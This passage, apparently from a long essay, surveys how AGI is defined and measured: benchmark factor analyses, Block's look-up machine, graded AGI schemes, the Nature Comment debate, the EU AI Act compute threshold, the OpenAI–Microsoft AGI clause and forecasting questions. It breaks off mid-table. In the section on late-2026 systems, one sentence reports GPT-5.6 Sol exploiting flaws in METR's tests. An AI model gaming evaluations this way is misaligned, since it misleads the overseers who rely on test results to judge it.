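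Krakauer also reports that, with the first component removed, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks are negative, and he takes this as evidence that models gain one ability at the expense of another. Much of this pattern is a mathematical consequence of removing the component. His five benchmarks have almost equal weights in it, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average from its scores. The remaining differences for each model must add up to zero, and if they vary equally across benchmarks, their average correlation has to be −0.25. Krakauer's average is −0.24. Which pairs are negative may still be informative, and the clearest case is school arithmetic and graduate science, at −0.80.

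### Why scores rise together

Newer language models are better at almost everything, which makes scores on different benchmarks correlate, just as age makes foot size and vocabulary correlate in children. In Krakauer's data, release date alone explains between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance on each benchmark. With this trend removed, the first component's share of the variance falls from 90 to 77 per cent, so most of the common pattern remains.

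Model size is another possible cause. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that controlling for the number of parameters reduced the average correlation between scores on 19 sets of reasoning and language tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Scale also includes the amount of training text, which may differ greatly between models with the same number of parameters, so some of the remaining correlation could still come from scale.

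Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a proxy for model size. In a standard analysis of the 19 sets, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the factors explained. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes model size and allows scores to level off near the top and bottom of the scale, two factors account for 41 and 36 per cent. But leaving size out while still allowing for the levelling off gives almost the same split, 41 and 37 per cent. The change therefore comes from how Kearns relates scores to ability, not from controlling for size.

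Even a complete correction for size would be hard to interpret, because the correlations would look alike under two different explanations. A larger model may be better at everything because it has more of some general ability, in which case removing the effect of size also removes part of that ability. Or size may improve fifty unrelated abilities at once, as a larger budget improves a school's laboratories, sports hall and library.

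None of these analyses removes the effect of shared training data. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Training on more of it exposes a model to more history and more chemistry, so its scores in both will rise even if it uses nothing from one subject in the other. Companies also tune their models for the same well-known benchmarks.

A common factor can appear even when no single ability is common to all the tests. Godfrey Thomson made this point against Spearman in 1916. Suppose that reading, arithmetic and memory are completely unrelated skills of equal importance. A test of word problems needs reading and arithmetic, a history test needs reading and memory, and a mental arithmetic test needs arithmetic and memory. No skill appears in all three tests, but each pair of tests shares one skill out of two. Every pair therefore correlates at 0.5, and the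 first component accounts for 67 per cent of the variance, which is almost exactly the share Ilić and Gignac found.

Dhar and colleagues use a similar argument against realism. If overlapping demands can explain the correlations, they see no need to add a hidden intelligence, which brings "conceptual weight without operational gains". The claim that there are no operational gains is too strong, because hidden factors are useful for prediction. Kearns estimated models' abilities from 18 of the 19 sets of tasks and used them to predict scores on the one left out, with smaller errors than an existing method based on principal components. A factor can help with prediction without being a cause, just as a price index helps a government forecast pension spending without making prices rise.

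Experiments could distinguish a shared ability from separate ones better than more correlations could. A developer might train several copies of one model, each on extra material in a single subject, and measure how much each copy improves in subjects that have little content in common with it. The more widely the gains spread, the stronger the evidence would be for a shared ability over separate ones.

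As with people's test scores, a strong common factor across models doesn't mean that any one model does equally well on every test. The typical model in Ilić and Gignac's sample scored 82 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and 9 per cent on school arithmetic problems, although the two tests correlated at 0.58. Some of that gap reflects the difficulty of the tests, but the correlation would be the same if all of it were a real weakness in arithmetic. Factor analysis can't detect a weakness that every model shares. If every model scored zero for storing new memories, as GPT-5 did in 2025, the scores wouldn't vary and so couldn't correlate with anything. The first component could explain 100 per cent of the variance in the remaining tests while every model lacked a basic ability.

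### Can breadth have a single scale?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that some systems have broader abilities than others, but deny that this breadth is a single quantity. Measuring it on a scale would require dividing mental life into types of task, weighting each type, scoring a system on each and combining the results, perhaps with a penalty for serious weaknesses. A system might score 3.56 under one such scheme, but they think there will always be another, about equally plausible, that gives a very different result.

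The choice of tasks is as open as the choice of weights. Judging the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't obvious that a single measure should combine this with verbal puzzles. Leaving it out would ignore a large part of human thought. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also mention environments such as the deep sea and interstellar space, where almost every human plan would fail. Excluding these environments favours humans, but even a list that included them all would still need weights.

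This is a good argument against an exact score, but many comparisons don't need one. When Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 in ten domains, GPT-5 did at least as well in every one, so no weighting of those domains can put GPT-4 ahead. A ranking can be fairly secure even with an exception. Suppose system A leads system B by 10 points in nine domains and trails it by 30 in the tenth. A has the higher average unless the tenth domain gets at least a quarter of the total weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves make this sort of judgement when they say that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

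The factor analyses strengthen this reply for language models. Suppose one tester adds up the scores on six of Ilić and Gignac's tests, and another adds up the scores on the other six. If every pair of tests correlated at exactly 0.73, the two totals would correlate at 0.94, so the testers would rank the models in nearly the same order despite sharing no tests. If every pair correlated at 0.1, the totals would correlate at only 0.4. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make their own claim conditional on the strength of the correlations, saying that a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations are weak.

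The agreement holds only for systems and tests like those in the sample. It doesn't help us compare a language model with a dog, a self-driving car or a person, whose strengths don't rise and fall together in the same way. Within the sample, it lets us rank systems but not measure how far apart they are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless there is a scale to measure it on. Saying that one model is twice as intelligent as another also requires such a scale, even if everyone agrees which is better.

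### The machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to show that results alone can't define intelligence. Its makers write down, in advance, every sensible typed conversation that fits into an hour. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation in the list that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line.

Block's machine would converse as sensibly as its makers. Since an hour of typed conversation could include algebra, legal advice and a request for a sonnet, it would also succeed at a wide range of tasks. Yet it only searches a list. Block concluded that it has no intelligence, and that intelligence therefore depends partly on how a system produces its answers.

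Nobody could build the machine, just as nobody could store every position in Go. If the judge can choose from 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn and speaks 30 times, the list needs 10^90 conversations, but the observable universe has only around 10^80 atoms. To converse well, a real machine has to use what conversations have in common, such as grammar, arithmetic and the way people usually behave.

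Block's claim was about what the word "intelligence" means, so the size of the list doesn't fully answer it. Even a machine that is possible only in principle can be a counterexample to the view that general intelligence is nothing more than broad success. Supporters of that view can either accept that the machine would be generally intelligent, which few people will find believable, or add a memory limit to the definition, as Majumdar does for other reasons. The limit seems better. It slightly weakens the idea that only results count, but a tester can check how much a machine stores without any theory of how it thinks. Block's machine is a much weaker objection to using success as evidence of general intelligence, because a list that can't exist is unlikely to explain any real machine's results.

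Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, raises a more practical form of the objection. Even if a system with general intelligence would pass a certain test, passing it doesn't prove that a system has general intelligence. Inferring that it does is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. For example, a student who has seen the answer key can get the same exam mark as one who knows the subject.

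Roitblat describes how a developer could pass the ARC-AGI puzzles by having a program generate all the grid patterns that fit the test's constraints, then having people label the ones that make sense and the rules they illustrate. The model would then only report what the labellers had decided. People could not check every pattern, because even a five-by-five grid in ten colours has 10^25 possibilities. A billion people, each checking one a second, would need more than 300 million years, and the real grids can be as large as 30 by 30. But labelling many thousands of puzzles is realistic, and a model trained on them would pass whenever the test used a familiar rule.

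Broad success doesn't logically prove a single underlying ability, but the same limit applies to every inference from evidence to a cause. A doctor can't deduce measles from a typical rash, so she asks how likely the rash would be if the patient had something else. A tester can likewise ask how likely a system would be to pass without a general method. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a system uses a general method, which passes any test of a certain kind 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise it uses a special method, which passes familiar tests 80 per cent of the time and new ones 5 per cent of the time. Passing a familiar test raises the chance of a general method to only 11 per cent. Passing a new test instead raises it to 67 per cent, and passing two unrelated new tests raises it to 97 per cent.

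New tasks will reveal that a system relies on a stored list of answers, provided that the list is short enough to exist and its makers couldn't predict the tasks. They wouldn't reveal this about Block's hypothetical complete list, because it has a sensible reply to every puzzle that anyone could type within the hour.

One of Roitblat's examples shows why new tasks can help reveal a solver's method. Removing two opposite corners, both red, from a draughts board of 64 squares leaves 62. The task is to work out whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover them. A program could try every arrangement and find that none works. A cleverer solver could notice that every domino covers one red square and one black one, while the board now has 30 red squares and 32 black ones, so no arrangement can work. Both methods give the right answer, so the answer alone doesn't reveal which one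 was used.

If the tester then asks about a board of 10,000 squares with the same two corners missing, the program that tries every arrangement will never finish, while the solver that uses the colouring argument can answer immediately. A system that succeeds on the large board has a method that works beyond the first case, but it may not have invented that method, since the colouring argument is in many textbooks.

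## Do present AI systems count as general?

People who define general intelligence by results have to decide how broad and how good those results must be, whether they come from one ability or many. Some researchers grade systems on a scale, while others want a yes-or-no answer.

### Graded schemes

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed a scheme called Levels of AGI in *Position*. It grades how well a system performs compared with people, and separately classes it as narrow or general. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and asking for help when needed. The examples below are theirs, and most date from 2023.

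| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
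| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

From Level 2 upwards, the comparison group for each task is adults who have the relevant skill, so a tester compares a system's English essay only with those of people literate and fluent in English. A system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they placed the chatbots at Level 1 overall.

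A system's rating depends heavily on what share of tasks counts as "most". Suppose a system is tested on 100 tasks. It reaches the 90th percentile on 55, scores between the 50th and the 90th on another 25, and does no better than an unskilled person on the last 20. If "most" means more than half, the system is an Expert AGI. If it means three quarters, the system is Competent, and if it means nine tenths, the system is Emerging. Morris and colleagues expect the right share to be very high but below 100 per cent, and do not give a number.

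They also leave open whether some tasks should be compulsory. If none are, a system could fail every task that needs long-term memory and still pass, as long as those failures stayed within the permitted share.

The choice of comparison group is also a problem. A typical solicitor drafts contracts about as well as other solicitors, but she would be far worse than the median pharmacist at checking prescriptions and the median programmer at finding bugs. On a list of specialist tasks, no individual human would reach Level 2. This is odd, because Morris and colleagues say that this level "best corresponds to many prior conceptions of AGI". A list of everyday tasks would avoid the problem but would be much easier for a machine.

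Should generality have only two columns? Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, think not. They argue that generality comes in degrees, and that nobody can reasonably forecast an AI agent's effects without knowing how narrow or general it is. Above a zero level for systems that can do nothing, they propose five:

1. The agent masters one task, such as a single game, and can't transfer the skill even to close relatives. AlphaGo is at this level.
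2. It masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games.
3. It works in several domains that call for different abilities, such as language, logic and creative work. They place ChatGPT-3.5 here.
4. It works in the majority of human cognitive domains.
5. It can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale distinguishes between narrow systems better than Levels of AGI does. Levels of AGI puts AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go, in the same cell as Stockfish, which plays only chess. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale would place AlphaZero one level above Stockfish.

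The scale is vaguer about how well an agent must perform. The first two levels require mastery, but from the third level on an agent only has to operate successfully. ChatGPT-3.5 qualifies, even though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that people had to check its output. An agent's level can therefore depend on where the pass mark is set. When Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 in ten domains in 2025, it got at least half marks in five, one short of a majority. With a pass mark of 40 per cent, it would have passed in eight and moved from the third level to the fourth.

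*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter scheme that drops the word "most". An agent reaches a level only if it clears a threshold in every family of abilities, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction. Its score in each family is its worst result on any set of tests in that family. The level named AGI also requires the system to keep improving itself without human help. The imaginary system with 20 weak tasks would fail if any family contained a set of tests made up of those tasks.

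None of these schemes included a finished set of tests. Google DeepMind returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which attributes much of the confusion to a lack of empirical grounding and starts from a list of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match.

### The case that AGI is already here

The claim that AI is already general predates the systems now in use. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models of that year, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, were already AGIs. According to Morris and colleagues, they based this on the models' ability to discuss a wide range of topics, do a wide range of tasks, work in several languages, handle more than text, and pick up a task from a few examples or none. Morris and colleagues answered that a model that writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct doesn't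 yet perform well enough. But they also placed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Level 1 of their own scale, which they call Emerging AGI. So the two sides could agree on everything GPT-4 did and still disagree about whether Level 1 should count as AGI.

In early 2026, *Nature* published a fuller case in a Comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who between them work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego summarises their standard as breadth, meaning abilities in several domains, plus depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. Examples of the domains are mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work.

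Chen and colleagues set no exact threshold, since they think any threshold would be arbitrary. People clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators clearly lack it, and we can judge new cases against those. They don't require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like way of thinking or superhuman ability, because no individual person has all of these. They then look at evidence in three tiers:

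- The first tier is about what a Turing test demands, namely basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans ever make.

They hold that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that this is more than we ask of people.

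Johnson mentions a March 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. A perfect imitation would only have tied with the humans, so GPT-4.5 probably matched the judges' idea of how people write, which is a different skill from thinking like a person.

The Comment also answers a series of objections:

| Objection | Answer |
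|---|---|
| Models state falsehoods with confidence | So do people, who have false memories and biases, and models are doing it less |
| Models have no body | Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech |
| Models don't set their own goals | An oracle that speaks only when asked can still be intelligent |
| Models have no inner picture of the world | Being able to predict what would happen if things were different is enough |
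| Models need far more data than children | A chess master who took ten years plays as well as one who took a single year |

The last answer shows which definition is being used. The two masters are equally good at chess, but if both were given a new game, anyone would expect the one who mastered chess in a year to do better. Chollet defines intelligence by this difference in learning efficiency, which Chen and colleagues set aside.

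The best argument for counting present AI systems as general is that it is unfair to hold machines to a higher standard than people. We credit other people with general intelligence after a conversation and a few solved problems, without looking inside their heads to check that they understand.

Testers can fairly ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person, as long as they hold both to the same standard. An examiner doesn't check whether an olympiad medallist can remember yesterday, because in people mathematical skill and the ability to form new memories nearly always go together. But GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Testers therefore have to check a machine directly for many abilities that they can take for granted in a person.

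### Replies from philosophers and others

In the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin says that knowing how engineers built a language model should change what we infer from its answers. He denies that this is a bias. His first example is a giant look-up table, which gives sensible answers without intelligence. He then compares the tester to someone buying an apple. A quick glance is normally enough to tell that the apple grew on a tree, but not once the shopper learns that many people have been working hard on convincing fakes.

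Maudlin is right that a model's history is evidence, but that is a reason for testers to be more careful. If they suspect a model has memorised the answers, they can set new questions. When another commenter asked whether good enough output alone could ever persuade him, Maudlin said no. He is then rejecting the definition of general intelligence by results, so no test score could settle the matter.

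Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do. He says we can explain what language models do as statistical prediction of the next piece of text. He would accept a claim of general intelligence only with evidence that this mechanism can't fully account for the system's behaviour.

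No machine could meet that condition, since every machine's behaviour comes from its mechanism. If neuroscientists completely explained the brain, the same reasoning would imply that no person had ever been intelligent either. We also learn very little about what a model can do from knowing that it predicts text, since that description fits both a model that fails at long division and one that wins olympiad medals. Bergen, who co-wrote the Comment, says that researchers don't understand why these systems work so well.

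Other replies at Daily Nous accept that results matter but disagree about which ones. Will Conner suggests that a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations, and pursue them adaptively. He considers the comparison with an oracle far too quick an answer. Daniel Story points out that the Comment first defines AGI by the tasks humans can do, then calls it anthropocentric to include tasks that need a body. Kenny Easwaran questions the assumption that humans have general intelligence, and doubts that Turing would have made it. By his count, Turing's 1950 paper uses the word "intelligence" only once after the title. Martin Peterson, however, found the Comment convincing.

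Conner's point holds even if we judge only by results. An oracle does very well when the contexts are questions, but running a shop for a year includes noticing, unasked, that the freezer has broken. So it's enough to ask how many of the listed contexts require starting things without a prompt, and we don't need to settle whether autonomy is essential to intelligence.

Goldfeder and colleagues cite the Comment as an example of the confusion that loose definitions cause. They challenge the idea that language alone is enough with Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, in which a machine has to walk into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. A language model fails this test because it has no arms, but that is weak evidence about whether it could cope with the kitchen. A fairer version would let the model give instructions over a video link to a person who does only what it says. A model that failed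 this version would have failed at something Hawking could have done.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects instead that the Comment slides from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters because people attach far more to "AGI", including, according to Morris and colleagues, companies' goals, predictions about jobs and the point at which extreme risks begin. Someone might agree that a model is intelligent in a fairly general way without expecting any of that to follow.

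In 2022, as Morris and colleagues report, Gary Marcus defined AGI as any intelligence that is flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. He added five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC games are irrelevant by this standard, because unfamiliar grid games aren't on the list and a high score doesn't establish reliability elsewhere. Morris and colleagues think failing some of the tasks may show that a system isn't an AGI, but they doubt that passing all five would show that it is.

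### One claim under six definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, sorts definitions of AGI into five families, plus a sixth position that refuses to define the term. It grades a typical example of each as high (H), partial (P) or low (L) on whether it supplies a usable test, requires breadth, is explicit about autonomy, specifies whom or what to compare the system with, and has a rule that stays stable over time. Aguilera Briones refuses to add up the grades.

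He then applies each family to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim is his reconstruction of a common argument, and the evidence comes from 2024 and 2025.

| Family | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Is the claim right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats humans at tasks | P | L | L | L | L | Yes, with a favourable choice of tasks |
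| Replaces human workers | P | P | P | P | P | Can't tell without evidence about jobs |
| Levels of AGI | P | H | H | P | P | No, only Emerging |
| Matches an educated adult in every domain | H | H | P | H | P | No |
| Learns new skills efficiently | H | H | P | H | P | No |
| Refuses to define AGI | L | – | – | – | – | Declines to answer |

Aguilera Briones's main finding is that the claim combines two families of definitions. It takes its standard of comparison, the educated adult, from the family that requires a match in every domain, but it counts successes on whichever tasks went well, as the first family does. A defender can reply that the strict families set the wrong standard, since a system that does most of what an educated adult gets paid for is general enough. Aguilera Briones accepts this as a legitimate argument for choosing one definition over another and asks only that people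 make it openly.

The grades deserve some caution because one person chose the definitions, wrote the rules and did the grading, as he acknowledges. The first family does worst partly because he wrote its composite example himself and left out the list of tasks that a serious proponent would supply. Chen and colleagues, for instance, require breadth, so his low mark for breadth wouldn't apply to them.

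Another weakness of the verdict in the fifth row is that it rests on the best ARC-AGI-2 score in a 2025 competition for cheap systems. GPT-5.2 Pro, which is closer to the systems the claim was about, scored more than twice as high by the end of that year. Astra's later results on ARC-AGI-3 reopen the question. The paper is right that evidence alone can't settle which definition to use. But once someone has chosen a definition, new evidence can change the verdict within a year, and may have done so here.

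### The strongest systems of late 2026

The five criteria give different answers for the best current systems.

| Criterion | Evidence | What it supports | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Expert-level results in many fields, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed useful | Broad success at computer-based tasks with checkable answers | How far it extends to work that needs judgement, or hands |
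| Evenness | Models are weaker at judgement than at coding; GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage in 2025 | Still uneven | A current model's scores in all ten domains, with and without saved notes |
| Reliability | In 15 models released up to mid-2026, reliability improved less than accuracy | Not yet enough for unsupervised work where mistakes are costly | How often people would succeed on the same tasks |
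| Flexibility | Astra played every ARC-AGI-3 game with the same general-purpose harness | One system for many computer-based tasks | How much engineering each real product needs around the model |
| Adaptability | Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Learning new games within a session | Earlier practice on similar games, unfamiliar formats, learning that lasts |

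These systems are clearly broad enough to reach Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's third level, and there is a good case that they reach the fourth. Whether they are Competent AGIs in the DeepMind scheme depends on which tasks are counted and what "most" means. The useless evaluations are the most interesting failure, because designing a good test is ordinary work for a researcher and has no answer key. As far as anyone can tell, that failure reflects a limit of the models, whereas METR can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours because of a limit of its tasks.

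It is harder to judge whether an AI system's abilities are even because saved notes can make up for some weaknesses. A score of zero for memory might reflect the model itself or a harness that discarded its notes, and a tester can find out which by running the model with and without saved notes. Saved notes cannot make up for weak judgement.

Some apparent unreliability comes from faulty tests. In τ-bench, 24 of the 50 airline tasks were faulty. If those tasks had always counted as failures, a perfect agent would have scored 52 per cent. Flaws in a test can also raise a model's score, as when GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in METR's tests. After Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty airline tasks, agents still reached different outcomes on repeated runs of the same request, and the most likely cause of those differences is the model.

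Chen and colleagues' comparison with human error is least convincing here. A commenter at Daily Nous points out that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge runs out, and he expects her mistakes to cluster there. Task difficulty predicts many of a language model's errors, so he overstates the contrast when he calls them completely unpredictable. But the professor still has an advantage, because Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models were no better than older ones at identifying which GAIA tasks they had failed.

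A system's success shows flexibility only if the system itself adapts to each task. A harness that serves every task can reasonably be counted as part of the system. But when engineers have to write a new harness for each task, the flexibility is theirs, as with the hand-crafted one that Claude Opus 4.6 used to get through a single ARC game. Astra's harnesses contained no solutions to particular games, so its success is better evidence of flexibility.

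The same model produced Astra's two best scores, so the difference between them comes from the harness. Neither score shows how much practice Astra had on similar games, though a record of its training data would largely answer that. Prior practice matters for generality because, as Morris and colleagues point out, developers can't prepare a system for every use in advance.

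## How do laws, contracts and forecasts decide what is general?

Researchers can leave a word such as "most" without a number, as Morris and colleagues did, but laws, contracts and forecasts need more precise definitions. Companies need to know whether a law applies to them, two firms whose payments depend on whether AGI has arrived need a way to tell if it has, and forecasters need to be able to show later whose prediction was right. Regulators, firms and forecasters have all replaced general intelligence with something easier to check.

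### Counting computer operations

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models. Article 3 defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition does not mention intelligence. Generality matters in this law because other companies build products on these models, so the developer can't foresee every use. The Act also treats breadth and capability separately. Developers of general-purpose models have some basic duties, such as complying with European copyright law, and the European Commission describes further duties for developers of the most advanced or most influential models, which may pose systemic risks.

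The Act doesn't specify how much generality is significant, so the Commission issued guidelines in July 2025. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a model counts as general-purpose under these guidelines if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The threshold is only indicative. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a model below it may still qualify and one above it may not, depending on whether the model shows "significant generality", which remains undefined.

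A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter and each token of training text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Here are four invented models:

| Model | Operations in training | Output | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^23 | Text | Yes |
| 1 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 0.9 × 10^23 | Text | Presumably not |
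| Weather model | 10 × 10^23 | Forecasts of wind and rain | No |
| Speech transcriber | 2 × 10^23 | Text | Probably not, since it does one task |

The two language models would probably perform almost identically, but only the one trained on more text counts as general. The weather model does not count, even though it took far more computing than either language model.

Where to set the threshold was also a choice. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that an earlier working paper proposed 10^22 operations. The Commission's experts analysed eight reference models, which took between 0.75 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The earlier threshold would have covered all eight, but the final one leaves out at least the smallest.

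The test doesn't require a model to be equally good at all tasks. A model that writes good letters in thirty languages but can't add fractions is as general-purpose in law as one that can do both, and GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage didn't affect its legal status. The test doesn't require adaptability either, so a model that never learns anything after training can qualify. It covers reliability only through the word "competently", and the compute threshold doesn't set a minimum level of competence.

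Training compute measures what developers put into a model rather than what the model can do. As training methods improve, models below the threshold will be able to do what once took a model above it. Compute is still a defensible choice for a law, because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model and can't improve it by training the model for a particular test. It also combines the model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, a reason given in the guidelines, as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The consequences of a wrong classification are also moderate, since a company takes on some extra duties or escapes them. Much more money depended on the definition that OpenAI and Microsoft used.

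### Rights that ended with AGI

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI uses the term AGI for highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". OpenAI still had this definition on its website in August 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides the definition into two requirements: breadth across kinds of work, and enough autonomy to do the work without a person directing each step.

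"Most" is as ambiguous here as it is in Levels of AGI. Suppose an economy has 100 occupations, and a system outperforms people in the 55 with the lowest pay, which together earn 35 per cent of all wages. The system outperforms people in most occupations, but not in most work by value. The Charter's phrase "economically valuable" suggests counting by value, but it could also mean any work that someone pays for. On either count, a system could be unable to do nearly half of the work in the economy and still qualify.

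The published evidence on Astra doesn't settle whether it meets this definition. Business Standard reports that it scored 59.3 per cent on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on one that tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. The definition depends on a comparison with people who do such work for a living, and neither figure comes with a score for them.

The definition gained commercial force in 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI. Their contract became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract defines AGI in almost the same words as the Charter. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's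 technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had added a financial condition. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. "Only when" makes the profit necessary but not sufficient, so Willison goes further than the reported wording when he asks whether AGI had become whatever could earn that sum. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit as an addition to the requirement to outperform humans, so a narrow program that made a fortune in advertising wouldn't have qualified. The condition is still a poor test of generality, because competition affects profits. If three companies had equally general systems and cut prices to cost, none of the systems would pass.

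In October 2025 the companies changed who decides. OpenAI would still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration, as OpenAI (2025) announced. The announcement named neither the panel's members nor the test they would use. In a joint statement the following February, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed that the contractual definition and the process had not changed. Two months later, they replaced most of the terms that had depended on it, as Microsoft (2026) set out:

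| Subject | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Sale of OpenAI's models to developers | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | On any company's cloud |
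| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not in the announcement |

The April announcement says that OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" but never mentions AGI. Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was gone, as did The Decoder in *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported this reading in September, when he told reporters that the term "AGI" was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

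The old arrangement gave each company a financial stake in whether AGI was verified. Quartz (2026) cites a source who told CNBC that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue. At that rate, OpenAI would have kept an extra $2 billion for every $10 billion it earned after the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would have lost as much. An outside panel makes sense when both parties have this much reason to be biased. A fixed date, such as 2030, makes more sense because both parties will agree on when it arrives.

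*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that at the launch of Astra, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and closed by welcoming the reporters to the AGI era. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. The timing fits this reading, since a formal declaration five months earlier would have started a process worth billions of dollars, while by September using the term had no such consequence. But Astra was also a much stronger model than its predecessors, so the contract can't be the whole explanation. According to Business Standard, OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials.

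Altman had already called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, while the contract still depended on it. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* reports that he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, preferred to aim for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would define what that means when the time came. This goal is narrower than AGI, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has reached it as long as OpenAI also defines it.

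One of the Charter's commitments still depends on AGI. If a safety-conscious project with good values comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping. The Charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. Applying that trigger would require a forecast as well as a definition of AGI.

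### Three definitions and their dates

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has two long-running questions about AGI, one on when the first "weakly general AI" will appear and one on the first "general AI system". *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists the criteria for the weak version, all of which a typical university-educated person could easily meet. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) used a different definition to survey experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests).

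| Definition | What AI must do | Median date, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general | Pass a Turing test; score 90% on questions that need everyday knowledge to work out what a pronoun refers to; reach the 75th percentile in a school mathematics exam from images of the pages; explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with less than 100 hours of play | August 2028 |
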